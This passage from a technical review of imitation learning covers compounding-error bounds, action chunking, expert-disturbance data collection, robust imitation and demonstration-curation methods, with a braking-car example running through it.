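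The bound is usually written without the factor of one half, as εH², which here equals 10 units of cost. Doubling the horizon quadruples the bound. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, credit Ross and Bagnell with showing in 2010 that cost can actually grow this fast, in a task with only three possible situations.

A linear bound, εH, gives 0.1 for the same numbers, but it needs two further assumptions. First, the error rate of 0.001 must hold in the situations that the policy itself reaches, which recordings of the expert cannot establish. The standard way to meet this assumption is DAgger, a method in which the expert labels those situations. Second, the task must be recoverable, meaning that one wrong action adds at most a small amount μ to the total cost if the expert acts from then on. Each mistake then adds at most μ, rather than the cost of the whole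 remaining attempt, so the total is at most μεH, or 0.1 when μ = 1.

An emergency takes away recoverability. If the braking car coasts for one decision 20 m from the obstacle, it can still stop with 6.8 m to spare. Coasting for one decision at 12.5 m leaves it 11.3 m when it needs 12 m, so it hits the obstacle at about 3 m/s. If that collision counts as much as a whole failed attempt, μ is 100 and the "linear" bound is back at 10.

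### Does a longer task have to be harder to copy?

Foster and colleagues argue that the quadratic bound makes behavior cloning look worse than it is. With an error rate of 0.001 per step, a policy makes an average of one mistake in every ten attempts of 100 steps. If each mistake falls in a different attempt, a tenth of attempts go wrong and the average loss per attempt can reach 10. But if the policy makes all 100 possible mistakes in one attempt out of 1,000 and none in the others, the average loss is at most 0.1. The share of attempts with any mistake therefore matters more than the error rate per step. That share is the same whether the expert or the policy is in control, because the two visit identical situations until they first disagree.

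Foster and colleagues then prove that a common form of behavior cloning, which penalizes the policy by the logarithm of 1/(the probability it gave the expert's action), keeps this share small however long the task is. For an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, the expected loss of return is at most

8R · ln(2|Π|/δ) / n

with probability 1 − δ. Here R is the largest possible return, |Π| is the number of policies that training chooses among, and n is the number of demonstrations. With a million candidate policies, 10,000 demonstrations and δ = 5%, the loss is at most 1.4% of R, for a horizon of 100 or of 10,000.

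The result assumes that the expert is consistent, that one of the candidate policies matches the expert exactly, that the policy uses the same network at every step (as most do), and that the largest possible return does not grow with the horizon. If the return does grow because each step can earn up to one point, the loss grows linearly with the horizon, which is still no worse than the usual guarantee for DAgger. If no candidate matches the expert, dependence on the horizon can return, and nobody knows whether a given network can reproduce a surgeon's decisions. If the expert is inconsistent, as people are, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with the square of the horizon, even when an expert can answer questions during training.

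In their experiments, Foster and colleagues used a neural network as the expert and gave the learner the same architecture so that it could match the expert. The learner's shortfall did not grow with the horizon for a simulated walking figure or an Atari game, but it did for a task of closing brackets in the right order, where longer strings required a more complex network.

*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives a much more pessimistic result for actions that can take any value in a range, such as steering angles and brake pressures. It proves that in some tasks lasting H steps, the error in use is at least 1.05^H times the best achievable error on the expert's data, apart from a constant factor and a ceiling. Over 100 steps, 1.05^H is about 130. These tasks look easy because they are stable, meaning that the effect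 of any nudge dies away exponentially, both with the expert in control and with no control at all. In systems that are unstable without control, like a broom balanced on a hand, the factor can be 2^H, and an error of 0.001 grows about a thousandfold in ten steps.

The proof uses two machines that the learner cannot tell apart. All the informative recordings show displacements in one direction, where the two machines and their experts behave identically. In the other direction, the learner has to guess how strongly to react, a quantity we call *a*. For one choice of the constants in the proof, each step multiplies a displacement by 1.2 + *a* on one machine and by *a* − 0.95 on the other. Displacements shrink on the first machine only if *a* is between −2.2 and −0.2, and on the second only if *a* is between −0.05 and 1.95. No value meets both conditions, so errors grow on at least one of the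 machines. Doing nothing in either direction would be safe on both machines, but then the policy would fail to copy the expert in the direction that the recordings do show.

When Simchowitz and colleagues simulated such a task, the cloned policy's error in use rose during training while its error on held-out demonstrations fell. Random actions did better than every learned policy. Yee and colleagues saw a milder mismatch between the two kinds of error when they trained on uncorrected sensor recordings.

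The two results are compatible because they measure error differently. Foster and colleagues count any difference from the expert's action as a disagreement. That makes sense for a choice among a few buttons, but it also counts braking at 5.99 m/s² as a disagreement when the driver braked at 6. Simchowitz and colleagues give an example in which n recordings reduce the size of the error to about 1/n while the chance of an exact match stays at zero. Every attempt then contains a disagreement, so the horizon-free bound is true but too loose to be useful. Rounding the brake command to seven levels would make exact matches possible again, but the rounding error can itself compound.

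Error doesn't always grow exponentially with continuous actions either. The walking figure has continuous actions, and its error did not grow with the horizon. Simchowitz and colleagues prove only that error grows exponentially in some tasks. An engineer may not be able to tell from the recordings whether a task is one of these, since the two machines in the proof produce identical recordings. Knowing how the machine responds to each action would help, because training could then reject any policy that makes errors grow.

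The proof for stable systems applies only to policies that respond smoothly to the current situation, keep no memory, and add the same randomness everywhere if they add any. Policies of other forms may avoid exponential growth in error. Better data may also prevent it for ordinary policies, because Simchowitz and colleagues show that plain cloning avoids exponential growth if the expert's situations are spread widely enough.

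### Predicting several actions at once

*Action chunking* changes the policy so that it predicts several actions from each observation and carries them all out before observing again. A car that works in chunks of five actions would observe the road, set the brakes for the next half second, and then observe again.

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, explain why a policy can reduce errors by carrying out a chunk of actions without responding to new information. Errors grow exponentially when the policy reacts badly to a small displacement, which makes the displacement larger, and then reacts badly to that. The policy doesn't react during a chunk, so if the system is stable without feedback, the displacement shrinks by itself. Suppose a bad reaction multiplies the displacement by five,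 and it then shrinks by 10% a step. After 16 steps, it has shrunk by more than a factor of five, so the next reaction starts from a smaller displacement than the last one did.

Zhang and colleagues prove that, with long enough chunks, the error in use is at most a constant times the error on the demonstrations, regardless of the horizon. The required length grows only with the logarithm of quantities such as the factor of five. Their proof also assumes that the policy would be stable in some model of the system, which need not be accurate.

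In a simulated task where a robot arm hangs up a tool, executing slightly longer chunks of predicted actions greatly improved the success rate, but predicting long sequences and executing only the first action did not. The improvement depended on a low-level controller that steers the arm toward each position the policy outputs, which makes the system stable. In a simulated running task without such a controller, chunking was disastrous. The tool-hanging policy had complete information about the scene, so its improvement did not come from filling in what a camera had missed.

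Chunking also delays reactions, which is a problem in dangerous tasks. In the car, the 16 steps of the example would take 1.6 seconds, and at 12 m/s the car would travel 19 m in that time. A child could step out at the start of the chunk, and the policy would not respond until the chunk ended. Chunking therefore suits a surgical arm with a good position controller and slow-moving surroundings better than emergency braking.

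### Disturbing the expert

If a system is unstable without control, Simchowitz and colleagues' result rules out any fix that relies on ordinary demonstrations alone, so the recordings have to change. One way is to disturb the machine while the expert is controlling it, so that the recording shows how the expert corrects it.

Laskey and colleagues introduced a well-known version, DART, in 2017. It adds random noise to the expert's actions and shapes the noise to resemble the learner's errors. This requires several rounds, since somebody has to train a policy and measure its errors before collecting more data. Zhang and colleagues analysed a simpler procedure with a single round of collection:

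1. The expert chooses an action u.
2. The machine executes u + σz, where z is a random push of at most unit size and σ sets the strength.
3. The recording stores u, the action the expert wanted, with the situation in which the expert chose it.
4. Some demonstrations, half in the main theorem, have no noise.

Storing the clean action u matters because a learner trained on the noisy action u + σz would copy the noise. In the running task with strong noise, training on the noisy actions was catastrophic, while training on the clean ones improved performance. Undisturbed demonstrations are also needed because noise shifts the whole trajectory, so a policy trained only on disturbed runs learns the area around the expert's path but not the precise path.

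Zhang and colleagues prove that the error in use then grows no faster than the horizon times the training error, divided by σ². Doubling the noise therefore cuts the bound to a quarter for the same training error, up to a limit set by how sharply the expert and the machine respond to changes. They assume that both respond smoothly and that the expert can recover from small pushes, but the machine need not be stable by itself. Purely random noise is enough because it carries the machine farthest in the directions where a policy's errors grow fastest, so the expert's corrections concentrate where the learner most needs them.

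In the running task, this one-round method matched DAgger and DART. The exact share of disturbed runs made little difference once there were enough of them.

### Steering toward the dangerous mistakes

Random pushes are as likely to move a car away from a wall as toward it. Qiu and colleagues designed MPC-SafeGIL to push toward the wall. The designer first defines failure, for instance as any contact with an obstacle, along with a distance to it. At each step of a demonstration, the method does the following:

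1. Draw a disturbance size at random between zero and a chosen maximum.
2. Generate hundreds of random control sequences, 500 or 1,000 in the main experiments, and simulate where each leads over the next one to four seconds.
3. Score each sequence by how close it comes to failure at its worst moment, and average the safest few into one sequence. Its first action estimates the safest thing to do now.
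4. Push the machine in the opposite direction, with the size drawn in step 1.
5. Execute the expert's action plus the push, but record the expert's action alone.

The learner then trains by ordinary behavior cloning. For the braking car, the safest action is full braking, so the method eases the brakes, and the driver's recording continues at a higher speed and closer to the obstacle. Searching for the worst push directly would require solving a game between the expert and the disturbance. Qiu and colleagues prove that one search for the safest action is enough if the control enters the machine's equations linearly. For other machines, this shortcut is an approximation.

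Researchers trained a simulated four-legged robot to cross a field of obstacles. With a maximum push of 30% of the control range, the resulting policies collided in 37% of runs. The collision rate fell to 34% with a maximum push of 50%, and to 19% with a maximum of 70%. Random noise improved neither safety nor success in this task, but DART helped somewhat.

The failure of random noise seems to conflict with Zhang and colleagues' analysis. A likely reason is that the expert was a planner that repeatedly searches for the best path around obstacles and can switch abruptly from passing on the left to passing on the right, which breaks the assumption of smoothness. The aims also differ, since a system can stay close to the expert's path on average and still hit a few obstacles. Random noise did help in a simulated car race, where the expert followed marked points on the track. On an unfamiliar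 track, cars trained with Gaussian noise went an average of 49 m before crashing or finishing a lap, and those trained with uniform noise went 43 m, compared with 68 m for MPC-SafeGIL.

Qiu and colleagues collected all the drone demonstrations in simulation, with pushes of up to half the control range. From 100 starting positions in a simulated test course, the MPC-SafeGIL policy flew safely 73% of the time and the plain cloned policy 41%. The researchers then built the course and flew each policy from 12 positions. The MPC-SafeGIL policy completed 9 flights and the cloned policy 3. If the policies were equally good, a gap that wide would arise by chance about one time in 25, so the improvement is probably real. But a quarter of the MPC-SafeGIL flights still failed, and the test used only one arrangement of obstacles.

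### How hard to push, and where

The experts in these experiments were computer controllers, which can't be startled by a disturbance or hurt in a simulated crash. When a person is in control, a disturbance strong enough to teach recovery can cause the accident that the training is meant to prevent. The simulated engine failure at Renmark was such a disturbance, and it left little room to recover.

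The distance left to stop limits how large a disturbance can safely be. To stop within 20 m from 12 m/s, the car has to brake at 3.6 m/s² or more. Its brakes can provide 6 m/s², so a disturbance could remove up to 40% of the braking throughout the stop without causing a collision. If the car is still travelling at 12 m/s less than a second later, with 13 m to go, it needs 5.5 m/s², and removing even 8% of the braking leads to a crash. MPC-SafeGIL uses the same maximum disturbance everywhere, which is acceptable in a simulator. On a real road, the maximum would have to shrink with the remaining margin, and someone would need to be able to switch the disturbance off.

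Too strong a push also wastes data. Qiu and colleagues warn that beyond some point the robot ends up in situations nobody can recover from, so little can be learned from the recordings, though they don't measure where that point is. Poor corrections are another risk. In the car race, they also tried DAgger, using the scripted driver to supply corrections in positions it would never normally reach. Its corrections were so aggressive and inconsistent that the resulting policy was worse than plain cloning. People who rarely make mistakes may also be out of practice at correcting them.

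People also react late. Zhang and colleagues assume that the recorded action is the expert's response to the current situation, but a driver with a reaction time of half a second is responding to the situation five decisions ago. If the noise pushes the steering differently at every decision, each correction will be recorded with a later push than the one that prompted it. Pushes that last a second or more would give the driver time to respond.

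It is reasonable to start in a simulator with small disturbances and increase them until larger ones no longer reduce the trained policy's failures or the expert starts to fail. The size of the disturbances should vary from run to run, and some runs should have none. Experts may behave differently in a simulator, where nothing is at stake, so they can then repeat a gentler version on a test track or on organs outside the body. The method needs a computer between the expert's hand and the machine, as in a teleoperated robot. With hand-held instruments like those in the rabbit study, a computer can't add disturbances, so the practical substitute is to move the instruments before the surgeon takes over.

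### When the world also changes

A perfect copy of the expert can still fail if the road is wetter or the wind stronger than in the recordings. *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning* (Gahlawat, Aboudonia and colleagues, 2025) divides the distance between the machine's path and the expert's into a part due to copying errors and a part due to differences between the real system and the model of it. It uses a separate layer of control for each.

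For copying errors, training matches the expert's action and also its derivative, which is how much the action would change if the situation changed slightly. For the rest, an adaptive controller compares the predicted motion with the actual motion many times a second and cancels the difference. Gahlawat and colleagues prove that the average distance from the expert's path never exceeds

ρ(copying) + ρ(model)

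where the copying term shrinks roughly as (log n)/n with the number of demonstrations n. The model term doesn't shrink with more demonstrations, because it depends on how large the unknown forces can be.

The proof assumes that those forces have a known limit, that the model is accurate along the recorded trajectories, and that any two nearby paths converge under the expert's control. Even then, the combined bound covers only distance from the recorded demonstrations, not from everything the expert might have done. In a small simulated test with 20 demonstrations, unmodelled forces destabilized the system without the adaptive controller, but with the controller the system stayed near the expert's path.

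Staying near the expert can still be unsafe if the expert passes close to a hazard. In *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning*, Aboudonia and Hovakimyan (2026) therefore change the training as well. They train the policy to match the expert under the worst distribution of situations within a distance ρ of each recorded one. They also add a penalty if the next position could break a safety limit. To allow for the uncertainty, they move each limit inward by ρ/√(δ/m), where δ is the accepted risk and m is the number of limits. With two limits and a 5% risk, the margin is 6.3ρ, so if the uncertainty is 2 cm, the machine is trained to stay about 13 cm from each limit.

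The test used a simulated drone whose expert flew a circle that just touched two boundaries. Policies trained without the new terms crossed into the unsafe region, even with the adaptive controller. The policy trained with them followed the circle where there was room and cut inside it near the boundaries.

"Distributionally robust" suggests more certainty than the 2026 method provides. Training weighs the safety term against imitation instead of enforcing it as a *constraint*, a condition the policy must never break. Aboudonia and Hovakimyan also chose ρ by experiment, but the margin protects the drone only if ρ is at least as large as the true uncertainty. They assume a known linear model of the drone and access to the expert's derivatives, which engineers can compute if the expert is a program. A human driver can't report how much harder they would have braked one metre closer, but disturbed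 demonstrations can provide an estimate because they show the same driver braking from slightly different distances and speeds.

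## Judging and selecting demonstrations

Recording experts under disturbances, in simulators and from awkward starting positions makes a dataset more varied, but it also adds late reactions, clumsy corrections and failed attempts. Before training, an engineer has to decide which recordings to keep and how much weight to give each one.

### What makes a demonstration useful

Success alone is too crude a test of a demonstration. For example, a driver might brake fully from 20 m for 15 decisions, then release the pedal and roll into the obstacle at 3 m/s. The attempt failed, but the first 15 decisions are worth copying. A driver who stops 5 cm short of the obstacle has succeeded, but a policy that copies that driver with a slight error could crash. The margin from failure, which is the largest error the attempt could have tolerated, therefore matters too.

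Demonstrations also need to be consistent, meaning that demonstrators act similarly in similar situations, and predictable, meaning that the action depends only on what the policy can observe. A driver who always brakes when a passenger shouts is consistent, but a policy with only a camera can't predict the braking. The last criterion is coverage, or whether a recording contains situations that the other recordings lack.

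These criteria can conflict. Suppose a driver notices the obstacle late, 13 m away, and brakes fully, but releases the pedal for one decision at 6 m/s and stops 0.4 m from the obstacle. The recording is jerky, hard to predict and close to failure. It may also be the only one that shows how to stop from 13 m, which would make it the most valuable in the set.

Belkhale, Cui and Sadigh (2023), in *Data Quality in Imitation Learning*, define quality by its result. A dataset is good if the policy trained on it stays in the situations that the expert visits. They prove that the distance between the two sets of situations is at most

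(1/H) Σ (H − t) · Dₜ

where t counts decisions from 0 and Dₜ is the disagreement between policy and expert in the situations that the policy reaches at decision t. In a stop of 20 decisions, disagreement at the first counts 20 times as much as at the last. Belkhale and colleagues also found that more varied situations did not always help, and that less consistent actions often went with worse policies. Their definition leaves out whether the expert was safe, so a policy that faithfully copies a late braker scores well.

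It also makes quality depend on the learner. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) introduced the Robomimic benchmark in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*. Six people of varying skill operated robot arms remotely, each providing 50 demonstrations per task. One simulated task was to place a square nut on a rod. Adding 100 demonstrations by the two least experienced operators to 100 by the two most experienced raised the success rate of a policy with memory of recent situations from 66.0% to 73.3%, but reduced that of a policy without memory from 58.7% to 46.7%.

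### How human mistakes differ from random noise

Researchers often make flawed demonstrations by replacing some of a competent program's actions with random ones. In *Self Supervised Detection of Incorrect Human Demonstrations*, Sojib and Begum (2024) argue that people don't err this way. They asked 15 people with no robotics experience to steer robots by tilting and swiping a phone, and collected 1,200 demonstrations of five tasks. The participants struggled with the controls, moved the robots into irrelevant positions or knocked things over, and then either recovered or failed. An expert added deliberate failures, such as throwing a spoon onto the table instead of putting it in a cup.

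Novices' genuine mistakes did more damage than deliberate failures. Replacing 20% of the expert demonstrations with novice attempts that eventually succeeded cut success on the nut task from 57% to 25%, while deliberate failures cut it to 45%. On a real robot picking up a spoon, success fell from 100% to zero with the novice attempts and to 10% with the deliberate failures. Random noise can also do serious harm. In separate simulated walking and running tasks, putting random actions into a fifth of the demonstrations cut the score by 8%, 6% and 55%.

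These results are hard to reconcile with Robomimic, where slow, inexpert demonstrations helped the same kind of memory-based policy. Sojib and Begum attribute the Robomimic gain to the extra situations that inefficient trajectories visit. Their experiment replaced 20 of 100 good demonstrations instead of adding to them, but that loss seems unlikely to explain such large falls. Their novices probably also strayed further from the task than Robomimic's least experienced operators did.

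Methods that learn well from flawed machine-generated demonstrations can fail on flawed human ones. Mandlekar and colleagues tested offline reinforcement learning, which learns from recordings and their rewards without new trials. On recordings of partly trained programs lifting a cube, one such method had a success rate of 91.3%, compared with 65.3% for behavior cloning. On the human recordings of the nut task, its success rate was 14.0%, compared with 52.7% for behavior cloning.

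Random errors tend to cancel out, unlike errors in a consistent direction. At 12 m/s and 13 m from the obstacle, the car must brake at 5.5 m/s² or more. If every driver aims for 6 m/s² and errs equally above and below it, a policy trained with a squared penalty learns to brake at 6 m/s². If 40% of drivers release the brake at that point, the policy learns the average, 3.6 m/s², and crashes, however many recordings of this kind it is trained on.

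Bedi (2026) tested this difference in *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics*, using a simple simulated arm that carries an object to a goal. In 40% of the demonstrations, the arm opened its gripper on the way and dropped the object. Success fell from 62.7% to 36.0%. When a good demonstration was compared with a flawed one, scoring by smoothness of movement ranked the flawed one higher about three times in four. The best method compared each demonstration's positions and actions with those of its nearest neighbours, and filtering with it restored success to 48.0%. Another method detected the flaw almost as well but brought success only to 37.3%, so a good flaw detector isn't necessarily a good filter. Bedi deliberately chose a flaw that action statistics would miss, and ran each test only three times.

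### Scoring demonstrations by predictability

Hejna, Mirchandani and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators*, combine consistency and predictability in one score. Their method, DemInf, uses the *mutual information* between situations S and actions A, which is how much knowing the situation tells you about the action:

I(S; A) = H(A) − H(A | S)

H(A) measures how varied the actions are overall, and H(A | S) measures how uncertain they remain once the situation is known. If a driver brakes in half of all situations and coasts in the rest, H(A) is 1 bit. If the distance to the obstacle always determines whether the driver brakes, H(A | S) is 0 and the score is 1 bit. If the driver decides by tossing a coin, H(A | S) is also 1 bit and the score is 0. A driver who never brakes is perfectly predictable but also scores 0, because H(A) is 0.

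DemInf compresses each situation and the short sequence of actions paired with it into a few numbers each, then compares each pair with its nearest neighbours. A pair scores low if many recordings match its situation but not its actions. DemInf averages the scores over each demonstration, and the engineer drops the lowest-scoring demonstrations.

It scores whole demonstrations rather than individual moments because the hardest moments are often the least predictable. In good demonstrations of the nut task, the score was lowest while the gripper closed on the nut, because the exact timing varied between demonstrations. Deleting low-scoring moments would therefore have removed the grasp.

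On two Robomimic tasks with camera images, policies trained on the demonstrations DemInf selected did better than policies trained on all of them, by more than 10% when the task was moving a can. When a real robot had to put a pen in a cup, training on all the data worked slightly better, even though the operators had deliberately spoiled half of it. Hejna and colleagues suggest that this harder task needed more data, even poor data. They also warn that the score favours pauses, because a robot that isn't moving is easy to predict. DemInf assumes that every demonstration succeeded, so someone has to remove the failures first.

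### Scoring demonstrations by their effect

A predictable strategy can still be a bad one. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, score a demonstration by estimating how much it helps or harms the trained policy:

1. They train a policy on all the demonstrations and run it, giving each run a return R of +1 for success or −1 for failure.
2. For each action in a run, they estimate how much each recorded pair of situation and action made the policy more likely to choose it. This estimate, called an *influence function*, comes from the gradients of the trained network, so they don't have to retrain it once for each demonstration.
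3. They multiply the influences by R and add them up. A demonstration gains credit for encouraging actions in successful runs and loses it for encouraging actions in failed ones.

In one experiment, a robot had to tuck a recycling bin under a shelf. Two thirds of the demonstrations slid the bin and one third picked it up. The researchers then redistributed the weight inside the bin, which made sliding unreliable. The original policy failed every time. CUPID traced the failures to the sliding demonstrations, and policies trained on its selections succeeded 84% to 88% of the time. DemInf rated the more varied pick-up demonstrations as lower quality, and policies trained on its selection kept sliding the bin.

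The benefit of removing demonstrations depends on the task. On a two-armed Robomimic task, Agia and colleagues got better results with less than a third of the data than with all of it. On the nut task, removing almost any demonstration reduced success. In both tasks, the most helpful demonstrations were not always the ones people had rated highest.

Lee, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Quality over Quantity*, replace the trial runs with a few good demonstrations that they keep out of training. For each recorded pair (s, a), they compute the gradient g(s, a), scaled to length 1, which is the direction in which training on that pair would adjust the network. The pair's score is

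max g(s′, a′) · g(s, a)

over all the held-out pairs (s′, a′). A score near 1 means that learning from the recorded pair also improves the prediction of at least one good action. Taking the maximum rather than the average means that a useful braking moment doesn't lose credit for being irrelevant to steering.

Lee and colleagues average these scores over each trajectory and keep the trajectories with the highest averages. When they selected individual moments instead, they got too many grasps and too few approaches, the opposite of DemInf's problem.

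With 100 successful and 100 deliberately failed simulated demonstrations, their selection produced a policy that succeeded 99.2% of the time, against 76.0% for the best rival method. On a real robot grasping a banana, the figures were 86.7% and 56.7%. In both tests they gave the methods the number of successful demonstrations, which an engineer may not know. Separating clear failures from successes is also easier than ranking successful attempts. The method also needs some good examples, ten in these tests, that can't be used to train the policy.

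### Is it better to keep everything?

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested several selection methods in *CuraEval*, using successful Robomimic demonstrations. After correction for multiple comparisons, no selected subset was significantly better than the full set. On the nut task, keeping the shortest half of the demonstrations gave 76.5% success, while a random half gave 70.7% and the full set gave 79.7%. Their version of CUPID, which kept three quarters, reached 82.0%. That is 2.3 points better than the full set, with an uncertainty range from 1.5 points worse to 6.1 points better.

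Some selections hurt performance. One method that looked for varied movements kept 75 demonstrations, only two of them by the more skilled operators, and success fell to 41.7%, compared with 62.5% for a random 75. CUPID's rankings were also unstable. When Xu and colleagues repeated the scoring with three separately trained policies, the rankings correlated at only 0.16 to 0.31.

An apparent benefit can also come from how researchers run the test. Keeping only the shortest three quarters of the demonstrations at first raised success from 76.7% to 86.7%. Those figures were the best results from any point in training, with 50 test runs each. When the researchers tested only the final policies, with 200 runs and a different set of starting conditions, policies trained on the shorter demonstrations succeeded 79.5% of the time and those trained on the full set 80.5%.

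By contrast, *Learning from the Best* (2026) reports that keeping only 50 of 300 demonstrations, chosen for smoothness, raised the success rate on the two-armed task by 16%. *CuraEval* did not test smoothness on that task, so the results don't directly conflict. But Bedi's dropped objects are a reason not to filter demonstrations of dangerous work by smoothness alone. Unless a team knows that some demonstrations are failures, it should start with all of them and remove some only if repeated tests show a benefit.

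### Giving fragile moments more weight

Selection keeps or discards a recording, but training can also count some moments more than others. Ciftci, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Small Mistakes Matter*, do this with a measure called SCRIM. It finds critical states, the situations in which a small error is likely to ruin the attempt. Coasting for one decision does no harm 20 m from the obstacle but causes a collision at 12.5 m, so the second situation should have a much higher score. The method works as follows:

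1. Train a policy by behavior cloning and freeze it.
2. Run it while a second network, the adversary, adds a small disturbance δ to each action. The adversary's reward is −1 if the run succeeds and 0 if it doesn't, so it learns which small errors cause failure.
3. From the same runs, train a critic, a network that estimates this reward from the situation and the action. A higher value means that failure is more likely.
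4. Score each recorded situation by how much the disturbance raises the critic's estimate for the demonstrator's action a: Q(s, a + δ) − Q(s, a).
5. Train a new policy on the same demonstrations, giving higher-scoring situations more weight.

If the critic's estimate rises from −0.9 to −0.3, the score is 0.6. On a cube-stacking task, a situation with a score two standard deviations above average received about 2.8 times the weight of one with an average score.

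The reason for weighting is a bound on how much worse the policy does than the expert. Apart from a constant and some small terms, the loss of return is at most the average of

(criticality) × (copying error)²

over the expert's situations. A policy can therefore reduce its loss most by copying accurately where criticality is high. The bound assumes that the expert's action is the best of the nearby options. If a driver made a mistake at a critical moment, SCRIM makes the policy copy the mistake more closely.

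The table shows the percentage of successful runs, out of 100 for each policy, in four simulated tasks.

| Task | Equal weights | SCRIM weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stack cubes | 68 | 91 |
| Turn a faucet | 39 | 47 |
| Insert a peg | 26 | 25 |
| Hammer a nail | 61 | 83 |
| Average | 48.5 | 61.5 |

Chance could explain the faucet result, but not the gains in stacking and hammering. Weighting did not help with the peg. Ciftci and colleagues found that SCRIM helps when the original policy makes larger errors at critical moments, which the peg policy did not. Weighting also can't teach a policy a recovery that none of the demonstrations include.

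Simpler ways of guessing which moments matter worked much worse. Giving more weight to moments when the robot was near the object cut average success to 2%. SCRIM often gave its highest scores to moments just before contact, when the gripper was still lining up with the object.

To check the scores, the researchers disturbed the cube-stacking policy only in the 5% of steps with the highest scores. The adversary's disturbances lowered success by 13 points at these steps, compared with 6 points at randomly chosen steps. Random noise of the same maximum size at the high-scoring steps lowered success by 1 point. This fits Qiu and colleagues' four-legged robot task, where deliberately harmful pushes improved the training data and random pushes did not.

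On a real robot arm, weighted training raised success from 56% to 76% at stacking cubes and from 56% to 88% at hanging a roll of tape on a hook. Each success rate comes from 25 attempts. If the policies were equally good, chance would produce a gap as large as the one for cubes about one time in 4, and a gap as large as the one for tape about one time in 40.

SCRIM can also grade whole demonstrations by their average score. One high-scoring demonstration left the cube balanced on the edge of another cube, while a low-scoring one left it centred. An engineer might give a high-scoring recording more weight because it contains critical moments, or reject it because the demonstrator barely succeeded. For example, an emergency stop could score high because the driver reacted late or because the obstacle appeared late, and only the second driver is worth copying.

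### Selection can require failures

Several of these methods require running an unfinished policy, which the engineer may be trying to avoid if the task is dangerous. The table gives the number of runs in the real-robot experiments.

| Method | Trial runs | Failures among them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DemInf | None | None |
| Quality over Quantity | None with good held-out demonstrations, 20 without | 15 of the 20 |
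| CUPID | 25 per task | All 25 with the recycling bin |
| SCRIM | 50 for cubes, 150 for tape | About 22 and 66 expected even without the adversary |

The last row assumes the policy failed 44% of the time, as it did when nobody disturbed it, although the adversary is meant to make it fail more often. Dropping a cube is harmless, but 22 torn arteries or collisions would be unacceptable.

Ciftci and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They rebuilt the cube-stacking demonstrations in a simulator and trained the adversary and critic there, without the robot. The resulting scores correlated with those from the real arm and peaked at the same moments. Weighted training raised success in the simulator from 40% to 66%, but they did not try the new policy on the robot. For surgery or driving, the scores would also depend on how accurately the simulator modelled the fragile moments.

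### How a filter can delete the only emergency

Even harmless trial runs can lead a filter to discard the wrong recording. Suppose an engineer has 100 demonstrations of the car stopping. In 99, the obstacle is visible far enough away that the car never needs to brake harder than 4 m/s². In the hundredth, a ladder falls off a truck 12.5 m ahead, and the driver brakes fully and stops half a metre short. On the road, such an emergency happens in one of every 1,000 approaches. An attempt counts as a success if the car hits nothing and doesn't brake harder than necessary.

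The engineer trains one policy with the ladder demonstration and one without it. The first sometimes brakes too hard in ordinary traffic.

| Success rate | With the ladder | Without the ladder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary approaches | 98.0% | 98.2% |
| Emergencies | 90% | 0% |
| Average on the road | 97.99% | 98.10% |

A filter that maximizes average success deletes the ladder. Over a million approaches, deleting it prevents 1,998 unnecessary hard stops but causes 900 collisions. The engineer probably won't notice, because 100 trial runs have only a 9.5% chance of including an emergency, and 25 runs have a 2.5% chance.

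Filtering by consistency is also risky. Sojib and Begum's method trains a policy and gives low weight to demonstrations that disagree with the rest. It assumes that most demonstrations are correct and that the correct ones resemble each other. When this holds, the method works very well, and on the spoon task it restored success from 20% to 100%. But if the engineer sets it to keep 80 of 100 demonstrations, its target is to discard 20 even if only five are bad, and the ladder demonstration will probably be among those discarded because no other demonstration resembles it.

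One way to catch the deletion is to compare the range of situations before and after filtering. For each recorded moment, the engineer computes the braking needed to avoid a collision, v²/2d, where v is the speed and d is the distance to the obstacle. The ladder demonstration reaches 5.8 m/s². If the highest value left after filtering is 4 m/s², the filter has removed every example where harder braking was necessary.

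The engineer can also test each type of hazard separately in a simulator, with the same number of runs for each. In ten simulated ladder emergencies, the first policy would avoid about nine collisions and the second none. The engineer can then reject any filter that makes the policy much worse at one type of hazard, however much it improves the average.

Testing by hazard works only for hazards that somebody has listed, and the braking calculation would miss a demonstration that is unusual because of ice. Distance from the nearest other recordings is a more general sign that a demonstration is unusual, but Bedi's best filter used the same distance to find bad demonstrations. A large distance can mean that the driver did something wrong or that something rare happened on the road, so a person should watch the recording before anyone deletes it. If it shows a real emergency that the driver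 handled badly, the engineer still needs a better demonstration of that emergency.

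## Learning a good policy from flawed demonstrations

Sometimes nobody can supply a better demonstration. If every recording of a ladder falling onto the road shows a driver braking late, a policy that copies the recordings perfectly will brake late too. To do better than the demonstrators, a learner can average out their errors, combine the good parts of different attempts, or infer what they were trying to do and do it better. Each of these methods requires information that the demonstrations don't contain.

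### How a learner can surpass its teachers

Averaging works when demonstrators make different mistakes. If five drivers each choose correctly between braking and coasting 70% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is right 84% of the time. If all five make their mistakes in the same situations, the majority is no better than one driver. If their errors are independent but each driver is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right just 32% of the time. An engineer who averages demonstrations therefore has to know that the errors are independent and that the right action is the most common one.

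In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a network to predict the moves in recorded chess games, and it sometimes played better than every player in the data. The network gives each move a probability. Drawing moves at random with those probabilities would reproduce the players' blunders, so the researchers used low-temperature sampling, which favours the most probable moves. The same change would help where 40% of drivers release the brake 13 m from the obstacle. A policy that copied the average action would crash, but one that picked the most common action would brake at 6 m/s² and stop. If 60% of drivers released the brake, that would be the most common action, and the policy wouldn't brake.

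A model can learn a good policy even when errors are common, if the errors vary enough. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on texts by simulated experts about a fictional world. When 100 experts each knew 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly. About 20 experts agreed on each right answer, while the other 80 gave wrong answers that seldom matched. A choice between braking and coasting has only one wrong answer, so all the wrong choices would match.

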